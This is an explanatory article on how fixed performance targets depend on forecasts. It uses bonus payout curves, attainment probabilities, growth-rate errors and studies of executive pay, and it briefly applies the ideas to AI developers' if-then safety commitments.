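# Fixed performance targets and the forecasts behind them: how they become miscalibrated and how they can be corrected

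## What is a calibrated target?

A performance target is a level of performance, or a date for reaching it, that is set in advance and has consequences for whoever meets or misses it. Targets appear in company pay plans, in statutes, and in the safety policies of some AI developers. Every target relies on a forecast, because nobody can judge whether it is demanding or lenient without some idea of what performance to expect in an ordinary year.

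A manager runs the northern shops of a chain that sells garden furniture. In December the finance department forecasts sales of €10 million for her region, and the company promises her a €20,000 bonus if she reaches that figure. In a dry year she passes €10 million by October without doing anything unusual. With the same bonus terms in a wet year, she finishes at €8.8 million despite working harder and better than she ever has. The weather is a common shock, an outside event that affects the results of many firms at once, whatever their managers do.

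In a similar real case, Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, followed 511 sales staff in 43 shops of a European clothing retailer from 2013 to 2018. Once a year head office set twelve monthly sales targets for each shop and did not revise them during the year. Staff who met the month's target earned a bonus of about a tenth of salary. Weather affected the chance of meeting a target, but in the opposite direction from garden furniture. Sunshine kept customers out of the shops, and a rainy fortnight could bring a hopeless target back within reach.

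In these examples, the attainment probability changes. This is the chance that someone will meet the target, given the information available at a stated time. For the garden-furniture manager, it may be 50 per cent in January, 20 per cent in June and zero by Christmas. Artz and colleagues counted a target as challenging but achievable while the chance of meeting it was between 10 and 90 per cent. After 30 per cent of the month, 65 per cent of targets still qualified; after 90 per cent of the month, 23 per cent did. Much of that decline is due to the passage of time alone, because every target is eventually either met or missed.

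A target is calibrated if the chance of meeting it is close to what the people who set it intended. A single miss proves little, because a target with even odds should be missed half the time. Better evidence comes from the record of many comparable targets, or from finding that the underlying forecast was wrong. Even a long record helps only if the people setting the targets had some probability in mind. The retailer's staff met 43 per cent of their monthly targets. Head office had wanted ambitious figures that its best people could reach, and a rate of 35 or 50 per cent would fit that aim about as well.

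### Wrong forecast, wrong difficulty, wrong measure

People who complain of a bad target may mean any of three things, and the cures differ.

The forecast may be wrong. Finance expected €10 million, but the market shrank, and a normal good year now yields €9 million. The manager now has a low chance of hitting a target that the company meant to give her even odds of reaching. Forecast error, the gap between what someone predicted and what happened, can be in the average, as here, in the spread of possible results, or in the growth rate.

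A target's difficulty may be wrong even when the forecast behind it is right. For example, finance may correctly expect €10 million while the company writes €8 million into the plan. Lenihan and Brennan (2023), in *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans*, found that large American companies did something similar when they set their chief executives' sustainability targets below the performance that the companies had already achieved. Those targets could be easy without any forecasting error. Whether they were miscalibrated depends on how difficult the board meant them to be. If a board wanted a near-certain payment and got one, the target was calibrated, and a shareholder who objects is objecting to the board's intention.

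The company may instead be measuring the wrong thing, as when the manager reaches €10 million by selling at a loss. Franco-Santos and Bourne (2008), in *The impact of performance targets on behaviour*, studied the sales forces of four companies and found this often enough to record the phrase for it, "hitting the target and missing the point". They list separately the problem of targets that nobody reviewed and that became outdated as circumstances changed, which is again the forecasting fault.

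Comparing the forecast with the result shows forecast error, at least when the gap is larger than ordinary luck would explain. Comparing the target with the forecast shows how difficult the target is. Neither comparison shows whether the target measures the right thing, which depends on why the company wanted the sales. Better forecasting would not have helped a manager who sold chairs at a loss to meet her target.

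### The usual odds

Most bonus plans spread the reward over a range of performance. The rule that turns performance into pay is called a payout curve, and it usually has three marked points: a threshold, a target and a maximum. Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy, describes the common arrangement, in which participants receive nothing below the threshold and pay stops rising at the maximum. Suppose the garden-furniture company pays €10,000 at sales of €8.5 million, €20,000 at €10 million and €40,000 at €11.5 million, with straight lines between those points. The manager now earns €12,000 for the wet year, when sales were €8.8 million, so the curve reduces the effect of the forecast error on her pay but doesn't correct the error.

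Designers commonly attach a probability to each point. *Incentive plan goal setting* (Benfrech and King, 2025), an article for the consultancy WTW, gave the rule of thumb and compared it with ten years of annual bonuses paid to chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a US stock index.

| Point on the payout curve | Intended chance of reaching it | How often bonuses reached it |
|---|---|---|
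| Threshold | 80–90% | 85–90% |
| Target | 50–60% | 55% |
| Maximum | 10–20% | 6–20% |

The fit is good, and it remained so when Benfrech and King left out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. It is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because a pool of companies in which half always hit their targets and half never do would also show a rate near 50 per cent. In Benfrech and King's worked example, a company reached its threshold six times in ten years, its target five times and its maximum four times, which is close to the norm for the target but far from it for the threshold and the maximum. The comparison also uses payouts, which include any corrections boards made after a bad year.

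Percentages of target are easily confused with the chances of reaching them. In Meridian's *Annual incentive basics*, a common threshold is 80 to 90 per cent of target and a common maximum is 110 to 120 per cent. These are levels of performance, and the chance of reaching them depends on how much the measure varies. Guidance from SHRM, the human-resources association, illustrates this with a maximum set at 120 per cent of target. For a revenue target of $1 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which may be reasonable. For a target of 10 per cent total shareholder return (the gain in share price plus dividends), it would be a return of 12 per cent, which is barely harder to reach than the target.

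Some advisers therefore fix the probabilities and adjust the performance levels to match. Dunshee (2018), in *Why It’s Wrong to Focus on “Target” Performance*, summarised a memo in which the consultancy Semler Brossy suggests resetting the threshold and the maximum every year, so that the company expects a 90 per cent chance of passing the threshold and a 10 per cent chance of passing the maximum. In an uncertain year, the range around the same target is wider.

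Budgets inside companies have followed a different norm. Merchant and Manzoni (1989), in *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, studied 54 profit centres (divisions that answer for their own profit) in 12 corporations. Most of the budget targets were achievable eight or nine years in ten. Management accounting textbooks mostly recommended targets with less than a 50 per cent chance of being met, arguing that harder targets motivate best. The managers said their budgets were still a considerable challenge, though they had some interest in saying so. They also said achievable targets improved corporate reporting, resource planning and control, advantages that had little to do with effort.

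A budget like that is set at the level the consultants call a threshold. If a profit centre misses its budget five years in ten, the budget is therefore badly miscalibrated, whereas a chief executive's bonus plan is working as designed when the target is missed that often.

### Why no single probability is right

Franco-Santos and Bourne describe three psychological theories that disagree about how difficult a target should be, so motivation alone does not determine the right number. Vroom's expectancy theory predicts that very hard targets reduce effort because people see little chance of the reward. Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation predicts that effort peaks at intermediate difficulty. Locke and Latham's goal-setting theory holds that people perform better with specific, difficult targets than when they are told to do their best.

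An economic model explains part of the disagreement. Matějka and Ray (2014), in *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets*, assume that performance equals effort plus luck, and that the manager earns a fixed bonus for reaching the target. She adds effort until its cost at the margin equals what it brings in. With one measure of performance, the condition is

c·e = b·g(e − t)

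where e is effort, t the target, b the bonus and c a number for how costly effort is. The term g(e − t) is the amount by which a little more effort raises her chance of success. It is largest when the target equals the performance she expects to deliver, because a small push then often makes the difference. It shrinks toward nothing when the target is so easy that she will meet it anyway, or so hard that only extraordinary luck would do.

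If good and bad luck are equally likely, g falls equally on both sides of its peak. A target with a 70 per cent chance of success therefore motivates the same effort as one with a 30 per cent chance, but the company pays the bonus more than twice as often with the easier target. A company that fears losing its manager has reason to choose the easier target. If her outside prospects are poor and her salary cannot go lower, the harder one is cheaper. The published version, *Balancing difficulty of performance targets*, includes a survey of 877 respondents, mainly financial executives in small and medium-sized private companies. They put the average chance of meeting their financial targets at 69 per cent, and the question explicitly referred to earning the full bonus, not the minimum. The model leaves out risk aversion, and Matějka and Ray note that hard targets would motivate a risk-averse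 manager less.

That dislike matters for risk-sharing. In *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, Kim, Matějka and Park (2023) collected earnings targets from 630 American companies and estimated that missing the annual target cost a chief executive $714,000 on average, about 29 per cent of cash pay. An executive who could lose that much partly through luck will want something in return, and an easier target is one way to provide it. They found some support for this: targets were easier where markets were more uncertain and where boards had more reason to worry about losing the executive.

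Planning requires the sales figure the company expects, or a cautious one, even if a different figure would best motivate the sales force. A purchasing department that orders enough for €10 million of sales, when the chance of selling that much is 30 per cent, will usually end the year with unsold stock. Arnold and Artz (2019), in *The use of a single budget or separate budgets for planning*, observe that earlier research recommends separate budget levels for planning and for judging performance, but that most firms use one for both. A single budget cannot be calibrated for both purposes if they require different chances of being met.

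### Levels, dates and triggers

The sales target is a target on a level, because the closing date is fixed and the amount sold by then is uncertain. A target on a date fixes the achievement and leaves the timing uncertain, as when the company tells the manager to open five new shops by 30 June. A miss is measured as a shortfall for a level target and as a delay for a date target, and the growth rate determines how long a delay a given shortfall represents. Finishing 5 per cent below a level means running about a year late if the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year, and about four weeks late if it doubles every year.

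An if-then commitment is triggered by a model's capabilities rather than a calendar date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. An AI developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model if they are not. In his example, X is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is whatever stops consumers from easily getting that help. The level of capability that triggers the obligation is called the capability threshold.

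Karnofsky saw an advantage in the fact that people who disagree about when such a capability will arrive can still agree on the promise. But the developer still needs a forecast to prepare. He describes a company that expects models to cross the threshold in N years and staffs its teams so that the safeguards will be ready by then. If it plans for three years and the capability arrives in one, the wording of the commitment is unchanged, but the safeguards are two years from completion. The attainment probability here is the chance that the safeguards are ready before the capability arrives. Unlike a sales manager in December, the developer can gain time by pausing, so it can keep the promise despite a bad forecast if it is willing to accept the delay.

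When a forecast fails, the target can change in three ways. An after-the-fact adjustment changes the target, or the result that counts against it, during or after the period and without a rule fixed beforehand. The garden-furniture board makes this kind of adjustment if it lowers its target from €10 million to €9 million after seeing how much it rained. A contingent target changes by a formula written in advance and tied to something observable, such as rainfall. If the formula is tied to the sales of rival chains, the target is called a relative target. An adjustable target stays the same unless someone decides to change it, on grounds and by a procedure that the plan stated at the start. Target revision, which means setting next year's target in light of this year's result, doesn't change the current target.

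## How does a wrong forecast change the odds of meeting a target?

The furniture chain's southern region has its own bonus plan. Finance expects sales of 100 next year, in units of €100,000, and the company sets the threshold at 90, the target at 100 and the maximum at 110. The regional manager earns nothing below the threshold, €10,000 at the threshold, €20,000 at the target and €40,000 at the maximum. Between those points, the bonus rises in a straight line. These proportions match the most common ones reported by SHRM, which are half the target bonus at the threshold and 150 or 200 per cent of it at the maximum.

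To turn the forecast into odds, finance needs a second number, the spread (formally the standard deviation), which describes how far results tend to land from the forecast. Suppose the spread is 10 and results follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, so that about two years in three finish between 90 and 110. The chance of reaching a level T is then

P = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where μ is the mean, or the result to expect on average, and σ is the spread. The fraction (T − μ)/σ is the distance from the expected result up to the target, counted in spreads. Φ is a standard function, available in any spreadsheet, that gives the share of outcomes falling below a point that many spreads above the mean. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share at or above that point.

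For the maximum, the fraction is (110 − 100)/10 = 1. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the manager has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 110. The chance of reaching the threshold, which is one spread below the mean, is 84 per cent, and the chance of reaching the target, which is at the mean, is 50 per cent. These odds match the pay consultants' rule of thumb. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, trace a version of this calculation back to the 1960s, when a forecaster named McCrory used the normal curve to work out the chance of reaching a targeted level of technical progress by a given date.

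If the forecast is wrong, the plan still contains 90, 100 and 110, but the true μ or σ differs from the one finance used.

| True position | Chance of 90 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 110 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast: mean 100, spread 10 | 84% | 50% | 16% | €21,600 |
| Mean 88, spread 10 | 42% | 12% | 1% | €7,700 |
| Mean 115, spread 10 | 99% | 93% | 69% | €36,300 |
| Mean 100, spread 20 | 69% | 50% | 31% | €20,900 |

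The average bonus is the sum of every payment on the curve weighted by its probability. The manager gets €10,000 for reaching 90, another €1,000 for each point from there to 100, and €2,000 for each point from 100 to 110. When the forecast is right, those parts are worth an average of €8,413, €6,844 and €6,313, or about €21,600 in total. That is more than the €20,000 paid for hitting the target exactly, because the curve climbs steeply above the target.

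A wet year that lowers expected sales by 12 per cent cuts the average bonus by 64 per cent. A dry year that raises them by 15 per cent adds 68 per cent. (A contingent target that fell by 12 points with the rain would bring the odds back to 84, 50 and 16.)

The effect of a forecast error on the odds depends on its size relative to the spread. If sales were so steady that the spread was only 5, the same 12-point error would leave the manager with less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100. With a spread of 40, she would still have a 38 per cent chance. Steady businesses are easier to forecast, so they should make fewer errors of that size, but each one reduces their chance of meeting the target by more.

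### A good average with too narrow a range

In the last row of the table, the forecast average was right, the odds of hitting the target are still even, and the average bonus has dropped by only about €600. Yet the chance of earning nothing has risen from 16 to 31 per cent, and so has the chance of earning the maximum. A board that checked only how often its manager hit the target would miss this change. Workspan Daily's *Should Your CEO Incentive Payouts Follow a Bell-Shaped Curve?* (2025) observes that companies with an appetite for risk may prefer plans that often pay zero or the maximum. This board might even like the result, but it did not set out to choose such a plan.

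Managers seem to underestimate how widely results can vary around their forecasts. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) used a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which senior managers, mostly finance chiefs, gave five possible figures for their own firm's sales growth over the coming year and a probability for each. Their forecasts were not too optimistic on average, but their probabilities implied that they expected to be wrong by about 4 percentage points, and they were wrong by about 18.

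Stock market forecasts show a similar pattern. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of market returns from executives over ten years. Returns fell within the executives' 80 per cent ranges only 36 per cent of the time. If the forecasts were centred correctly and returns were normally distributed, the true spread was about 2.7 times what those ranges implied. Executives who did badly on this test also gave ranges that were too narrow for their own firms. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that finance chiefs widen their ranges considerably after a miss, but not enough to correct the problem.

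If a board based its threshold and maximum on forecasts as overconfident as those in Barrero's survey, where the true spread was 4.5 times the stated one, the manager would reach the threshold in about six years out of ten and the maximum in about four. Chief executives' bonuses in WTW's ten-year record, reported by Workspan Daily, were far from these odds and close to the rule of thumb. Boards probably set their ranges by custom or from past results, without asking executives how unsure they are. Later corrections to bonuses may also have brought the recorded payouts closer to the rule of thumb.

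Barrero also found that managers whose sales were growing fast were too optimistic about the following year, while those whose sales were shrinking were too pessimistic. Each additional point of current growth was associated with about 0.2 points more overestimation, so a forecast made when growth was 20 points above normal would tend to be about 4 points too high. In the southern region, that would put the true mean at 96 and the odds of reaching 100 at 34 per cent. Targets set this way would be too hard after booms and too easy after slumps, even though the average error could still be close to zero over a long enough period.

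### Growth rates and deadlines

A target several years away depends on a forecast growth rate, and an error in that rate compounds every year. For example, a company that starts at 100 and plans to grow 20 per cent a year will fall further behind its plan each year if the true rate is 10 per cent.

| Year | Planned level | Expected level at the true rate | Shortfall | Chance of reaching the plan |
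|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 8% | 19% |
| 2 | 144 | 121 | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 173 | 133 | 23% | 7% |

The last column assumes that luck moves the result by about 10 per cent in a typical year, and that the company meant to have even odds throughout. Good and bad years partly cancel, so after three years the spread due to luck is about 17 per cent (10 per cent times the square root of three). The error in the growth rate never cancels, so it grows faster than the spread due to luck, and the odds of meeting the target keep falling.

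Farmer and Lafond built a forecasting model on this distinction and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. In the model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. A forecaster estimates the steady amount by averaging the past m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error (the square of its spread) is

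K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term is accumulated luck. The second comes from having estimated the growth rate from a limited record, and it increases with the square of the horizon. The terms are equal when τ = m, so a ten-year forecast made from ten years of data has twice the variance that luck alone would produce. Many of the cost histories that Farmer and Lafond used had only 15 or 20 data points, which makes the second term hard to ignore for anyone setting a target a decade away.

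Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each point in past data, using only the data up to that point, and compared the errors with those their theory predicted. The fit was good once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. They could then give the odds of different outcomes, whereas most forecasters give a single projection. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert judgement has sometimes been much less accurate than a simple trend. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

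Deadlines are sensitive to growth rates in a different way. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, and a company promises that it will reach 64 times its present level within 36 months. That takes six doublings, and

time needed = doubling time × number of doublings

so the expected arrival is at month 36. If other accidents spread the arrival date by three months either way, the company has even odds of meeting its deadline. Now let the true doubling time be seven months. The expected arrival moves to month 42, two spreads late, and the chance of success falls to 2 per cent. With a doubling time of five months it would be 98 per cent. An error of one month in the doubling time has become an error of six months in the date, because the growth has to go through six doublings, and a more distant goal would involve more of them.

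On a level target, the same error appears as a shortfall or an excess. The plan puts the quantity at 64 by month 36, but it would be about 35 if it doubled every seven months and 147 if it doubled every five. Measured AI capability has grown on roughly this kind of trend, and a shorter doubling time leaves a developer with an if-then commitment fewer months to prepare safeguards.

### Why effort falls at both extremes

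These calculations treat the expected result as fixed, although it depends partly on the manager's effort. In Matějka and Ray's model, a little more effort raises the expected bonus by the full bonus multiplied by g, the gain in the odds of meeting the target. For a normal distribution, g is the height of the bell curve at the target. The next table shows how much one more point of expected sales (€100,000) is worth to the southern manager when the spread is 10. One column assumes an all-or-nothing bonus of €20,000 for reaching 100, and the other uses her actual payout curve.

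| Expected sales | Chance of reaching 100 | Added chance from one more point | Value, all-or-nothing bonus | Value, payout curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1% | 0.04 points | €9 | €80 |
| 88 | 12% | 1.9 points | €390 | €900 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.0 points | €800 | €1,270 |
| 115 | 93% | 1.3 points | €260 | €560 |
| 130 | 99.9% | 0.04 points | €9 | €40 |

The manager who expects 70 is certain to miss the target and the one who expects 130 is certain to meet it, so neither has much reason to open the shops early on Saturday. The payout curve gives managers more reason to do so in moderately bad years, because at 88 they still have a fair chance of crossing the threshold, but it makes little difference at the extremes.

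A manager is more likely to keep easing off when she expects to miss her target badly than when she expects to beat it easily. If she expects sales of 88 against a target of 100 and decides that the year is lost, she might let expected sales slip to 83. Her chance of reaching the target then falls from 12 to 4 per cent, further effort improves it even less, and she has reason to ease off again. If she expects 115, easing off brings her back towards the target, where effort makes more difference, so she tends to stop. *Balancing difficulty of performance targets* shows the same asymmetry mathematically: a given change in the target affects effort more when the target is above expected performance than when it is the same distance below. A forecast that is too high may therefore reduce effort more than one that is too low by the same amount.

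A wider spread also weakens the incentive, even when the target equals the mean. With a spread of 20, one more point of expected sales raises the chance of reaching 100 by only 2 percentage points instead of 4. A company with an all-or-nothing bonus would have to double it to keep the same reward for effort. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, a description of a theoretical study of optimal targets, reports more generally that the best bonus increases with risk if the manager does not mind risk. If she minds it enough, the company does better to lower the target and pay a smaller bonus.

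*Recognition Rules and Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) models how accounting rules affect bonuses and finds that floors and caps do not always weaken effort. In the model, when accounts fail to record gains that a business has really made, measured performance stays close to the range in which pay varies, even if the underlying business is far outside it. Effort then need not fall. Floors and caps do weaken effort, as critics usually expect, when accounts record gains that do not exist.

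A manager who cannot raise her odds of meeting a target by working harder may do so by taking more risk. Suppose the southern manager expects 88 and could replace her usual stock with an untried range that might sell very well or hardly at all. If that doubles the spread to 20, her chance of reaching 100 rises from 12 to 27 per cent. Even if the new range lowered expected sales to 86, her chance would be 24 per cent, so the gamble would still be worth taking. In Bonham's model, a bonus that depends on clearing a hurdle likewise leads the manager to give up some expected performance for a better chance of clearing it. If she expected 115, anything that narrowed the spread would help her instead, including turning down good but risky ideas.

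### Resetting a $3 million target

If a target affects how much risk a manager takes, a company that resets the target after a new forecast has to decide what to preserve. *Utility - Probability Duality*, by Abbas and Matheson, gives an example in which the natural answers differ by more than a million dollars.

A project manager has a revenue target of $3 million. The forecast is a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, here zero and $10 million. Two numbers set its shape. The original forecast is Beta(4,6), with a mean of $4 million. The manager then discovers a better alternative, which changes the forecast to Beta(6,3), with a mean of about $6.7 million, and makes beating $3 million nearly certain. Abbas and Matheson worry, for the reason shown in the previous table, that operational managers would no longer try hard to reach the upper part of the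 forecast.

They choose the new target by holding the company's attitude to risk constant. Their method uses a utility function, a curve that shows how much the company values each possible revenue, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A company that dislikes risk values the first million more than the tenth. The size of that difference depends on its risk tolerance, a sum of money that is smaller for more cautious companies. For any forecast, the method sets the target so that the manager's probability of beating it equals the company's expected utility. If every project's target is set this way, a manager who picks the project most likely to beat its target also picks the one the company values most.

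To reset the target, Abbas and Matheson first calculate the risk tolerance that would have produced the old $3 million target, which is $2.3 million. They then apply the same tolerance to the new forecast, which gives a target of $4.1 million. By their figures, the manager's chance of success rises from 85 to 95 per cent.

The 85 per cent appears to be a mistake. A Beta(4,6) on this scale gives a 73 per cent chance of exceeding $3 million. A Beta(5,6) would give 85 per cent, so the distribution's shape may have been misprinted. With the forecast as printed, the old target implies a risk tolerance of about $3 million, and the same method gives a new target of about $4.5 million.

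| What stays the same | New target | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | $3.0 million | 99% |
| Risk tolerance, as Abbas and Matheson calculate it | $4.1 million | 94% |
| Risk tolerance, recalculated | $4.5 million | 91% |
| Target as a share of the mean forecast (75%) | $5.0 million | 86% |
| Chance of success (73%) | $5.8 million | 73% |

Anyone who defines a calibrated target as one with the intended odds will prefer the last row. Abbas and Matheson reject targets set at a fixed probability because they don't reflect what the company values, and so can't help the manager choose between projects. If every project has the same 73 per cent chance of success, she has no reason to look for a better one. In their example, she found the improvement herself, but a $5.8 million target would leave her chance of success unchanged. The recalculated risk-tolerance rule raises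 it by 18 percentage points.

That argument is much weaker if the forecast improved because a competitor went bankrupt. The manager did nothing to deserve better odds, and a $5.8 million target restores the difficulty that the company originally chose. The method also assumes that the company trusts the manager's probabilities, but the company has reason to doubt them because a more pessimistic forecast would get her an easier target.

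Recalibrating the target could therefore mean setting it at $4.5 million or $5.8 million here. A plan that promises recalibration needs to specify, before the new forecast arrives, what will stay constant and whether that depends on who or what caused the forecast to change. Afterwards, the manager will have an incentive to favour the lower figure.

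## How are targets in executive pay set, and how well do they match their forecasts?

A company that distrusts a manager's forecast can compare it with someone else's. This is easy when the manager is the chief executive of a large listed company, because analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of its profits. A pay committee of directors approves the annual bonus plan and can consult those forecasts alongside last year's results and the company's own budget. In December 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, began requiring companies to disclose the thresholds, targets and maximums in executives' bonus plans. Some still withhold them, arguing that competitors could use the information.

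### From last year's result to this year's target

Committees commonly start from last year's target or result and adjust it for expected changes. A budget contains newer information, but managers write it knowing it may become their target. *The Use of External Performance Expectations in the Target Setting* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a US retailer that let store managers help set their own goals when it introduced a bonus plan. The managers chose lower goals and then tended to barely meet them.

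Analysts' forecasts cost the committee almost nothing and are harder for managers to control. The biotechnology company Biogen told shareholders in 2014 that it considered them, along with internal forecasts and the performance of similar companies, when setting annual goals. To see how common this is, Kwon and colleagues collected 1,179 annual targets for earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) from companies in the S&P 1500 between 2006 and 2014. The average target was about 20 cents, or 12 per cent, higher than the previous year's. The researchers estimated how closely changes in targets followed last year's result, the results of similar companies, expected growth, share returns and the forecasts that analysts had issued before the committee approved the plan.

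The target rose by 38 cents for every extra dollar of growth in earnings per share that analysts expected, other things being equal. Adding analysts' forecasts to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 58 to 70 per cent. Companies followed analysts more closely when those analysts had recently been accurate and when they agreed with one another.

Analysts and committees might be reacting to the same news, or to plans the company had shared with both. Kwon and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding the company's published forecast to the model. Analysts' forecasts still predicted the target, but the company's forecast no longer did. An unpublished budget could still have influenced both the analysts' forecasts and the target.

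It is less clear that analysts make targets more accurate. Kwon and colleagues reasoned that if a target used all the available information, the size of this year's gap between target and result should do little to predict the size of next year's. This year's gap explained 15.2 per cent of the variation in next year's. They estimated that it would have explained 16.6 per cent if companies had ignored analysts. The improvement is small, and the test is imperfect because a volatile business will have large gaps year after year, however good its forecasts are.

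### How often companies meet their targets

Companies met 63 per cent of the 2,257 annual earnings targets that Kim and colleagues examined, which were set between 2006 and 2014. In WTW's ten-year record, chief executives' bonuses reached target 55 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may be because the companies that disclosed enough for Kim and colleagues to study were larger and more profitable than the S&P 1500 as a whole.

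The definition of earnings also matters, because many companies leave certain costs out of the profit figure that decides the bonus. Kim and colleagues used the companies' own definitions. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2015) instead compared targets with published accounts, for cash and share awards to executives at 974 large companies. The 2016 revision kept only the 5,810 awards to chief executives. The median company beat its earnings-per-share target by one cent. A quarter of results fell at least 30 cents short, while a quarter beat the target by 15 cents or more, so the misses tended to be larger than the successes. These figures probably make targets look more accurate than they were, because the researchers used the version of earnings per share closest to the target when the accounts contained several.

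Targets can be accurate on average even when many are badly set, so Kim and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of each one. They first predicted how much a target should have changed, given last year's result, analysts' forecasts, the performance of similar companies and other information available at the start of the year. They counted any increase beyond that prediction as difficulty. If they predicted a target of 103 for the southern region and the company chose 106, the difficulty would be 3.

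Companies missed 29 per cent of the easiest fifth of targets and 46 per cent of the hardest fifth. These figures exclude companies with a loss in any quarter, which missed 58 per cent. Companies met even the hardest fifth more often than not, which may mean that boards rarely set very hard targets, or that the measure of difficulty leaves out some of what boards know. A board with good private news will set a target that looks hard only to outsiders.

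Kim and colleagues found that targets were easier when markets were uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how much the S&P 500 swung over a year. The easier targets may compensate executives for risk, or they may arise because uncertainty gives executives an information advantage over the board. Swings in the company's own share price made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit well with either explanation, since an executive's bonus depends on her own company's results. Targets were also easier at companies whose rules protected executives from being replaced. When a powerful chief executive has negotiated an easy target from a weak board, it is hard to say whose intention should count in judging whether the target is calibrated.

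A further test showed that targets adjust too little to news. When the available information pointed to a large increase, companies tended to beat even the higher target. Anyone with the public data could have predicted some of these successes, so luck cannot explain them all. Either the committees forecast badly or they left their executives some slack on purpose.

### Results that land just above the target

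El Paso Electric narrowly missed the $2.30 earnings-per-share target in its 2014 bonus plan, earning $2.27. If results vary smoothly, about as many companies should finish just below a target as just above it, but *Compensation goals and firm performance* found significantly more just above than just below.

The main test found this pile-up, known as bunching, for earnings per share but not for sales or profit. It also found none for goals that ranked a company against others, which are harder to hit exactly, because the other companies' results arrive later. A second method, which repeatedly drew random samples from the data, found an excess for all three measures, but drawing more samples makes a gap look more certain without adding evidence. The 2015 version reported significant bunching for profit, but it counted a company's result separately for each executive, which also exaggerates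 the certainty.

Research spending grew by $0.74 for every $1,000 of assets at companies that narrowly beat an earnings target, compared with $1.84 at companies that narrowly missed. After adjustments for company size, growth prospects and volatility, the companies that beat the target also had higher abnormal accruals, a common sign that a company has made its accounts look better than they should. The raw averages were almost the same. Accruals are revenues and costs that a company records before or after the cash moves, and the abnormal part is whatever a standard model can't explain. Companies that narrowly beat a profit target had held back selling and administrative costs.

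*Compensation goals and firm performance* does not claim that the targets caused these differences. Some managers may also have worked harder when they were close to a target. They had reason to, even where pay did not jump at the target, because managers who missed it were 1.5 percentage points more likely to be forced out the following year. That would more than double the usual risk, but the estimate relies on only 31 forced departures.

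Bunching shows that managers respond to a target, but it is weak evidence of whether the target was calibrated. Suppose the southern manager can always find one more point of sales when she is up to a point short of her target, perhaps by shipping an order early. If her expected sales are 100, this raises her chance of meeting a target of 100 from 50 to 54 per cent, and her chance of meeting a target of 112, set by finance in error, from 12 to 14 per cent. Her results would bunch just above the target in both cases.

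Bunching just above the target also does little to distort the record of how often companies meet their targets. A random sample of 50 earnings-per-share results had, on average, 0.87 more just above the target than just below it. If managers had created this whole difference by lifting results over the target from just below, they would have raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

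### Talking the forecast down

Managers can also influence the target before the committee approves it. Many companies publish guidance, a forecast of their own earnings, and analysts usually move their forecasts towards it. If the committee relies on analysts' forecasts to set the target, a chief executive who gives cautious guidance can get an easier one.

*Pessimistic Earnings Guidance before Annual Incentive Plan Approval* used 11,866 company forecasts issued between 2006 and 2015 to test whether guidance was further below the analysts' average forecast in the 90 days before a bonus plan's approval than at other times.

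| Step | Earnings per $100 of share price |
|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast three days before the guidance | $7.09 |
| Company's guidance | $6.79 |
| Analysts' forecast five days after the guidance | $6.94 |
| Bonus target | $6.72 |

Two findings suggest that this pattern is more than managers using their knowledge of the business to correct analysts who were too hopeful. First, when the bonus depended on earnings and not on revenue, guidance was more pessimistic before approval than at other times, by about 16 cents per $100 of share price. There was no such difference when the bonus depended on revenue and not on earnings. Second, more pessimistic guidance went with larger bonuses relative to target, which would be surprising if managers had simply predicted a bad year correctly. The study found no extra pessimism before the 2006 disclosure rule. The researchers interpret this as evidence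 that boards began to rely more on analysts once they had to defend their targets in public, but the comparison is weaker because most of the earlier approval dates had to be estimated.

Kwon and colleagues dispute the timing. They argue that managers talk forecasts down late in the year, to make them easier to beat when results come out, and have little reason to do so when committees are setting targets. They also found that targets followed analysts' forecasts more closely when the forecasts came before the company's guidance than when they came after it, so committees may have discounted the guidance. The guidance study found instead that the later forecasts predicted targets better. Neither result is conclusive, because the main comparison in Kwon and colleagues uses only 78 annual targets, and later forecasts might predict better simply because they contain more news. The contrast between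 earnings and revenue plans is harder to explain without some bias in managers' guidance.

The average effect on the chance of meeting the target is probably modest. Sixteen cents is about 2 per cent of forecast earnings, and in the table the analysts moved about halfway towards the guidance. If the committee follows the analysts fully, the target falls by about 1 per cent. For a company whose results typically vary by 10 per cent around the forecast, that raises the chance of success from 50 to 54 per cent.

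### How a good year raises the next target

Raising a target after a good year makes sense if the success is likely to continue, but a manager who expects the increase has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The ratchet principle and performance incentives* (1980).

Kim and colleagues estimated how much companies revise their targets when analysts' forecasts and other information stay the same. The next target rose by 78 cents for each dollar by which earnings beat the current one, but fell by only 50 cents for each dollar of shortfall. Kwon and colleagues found the same asymmetry.

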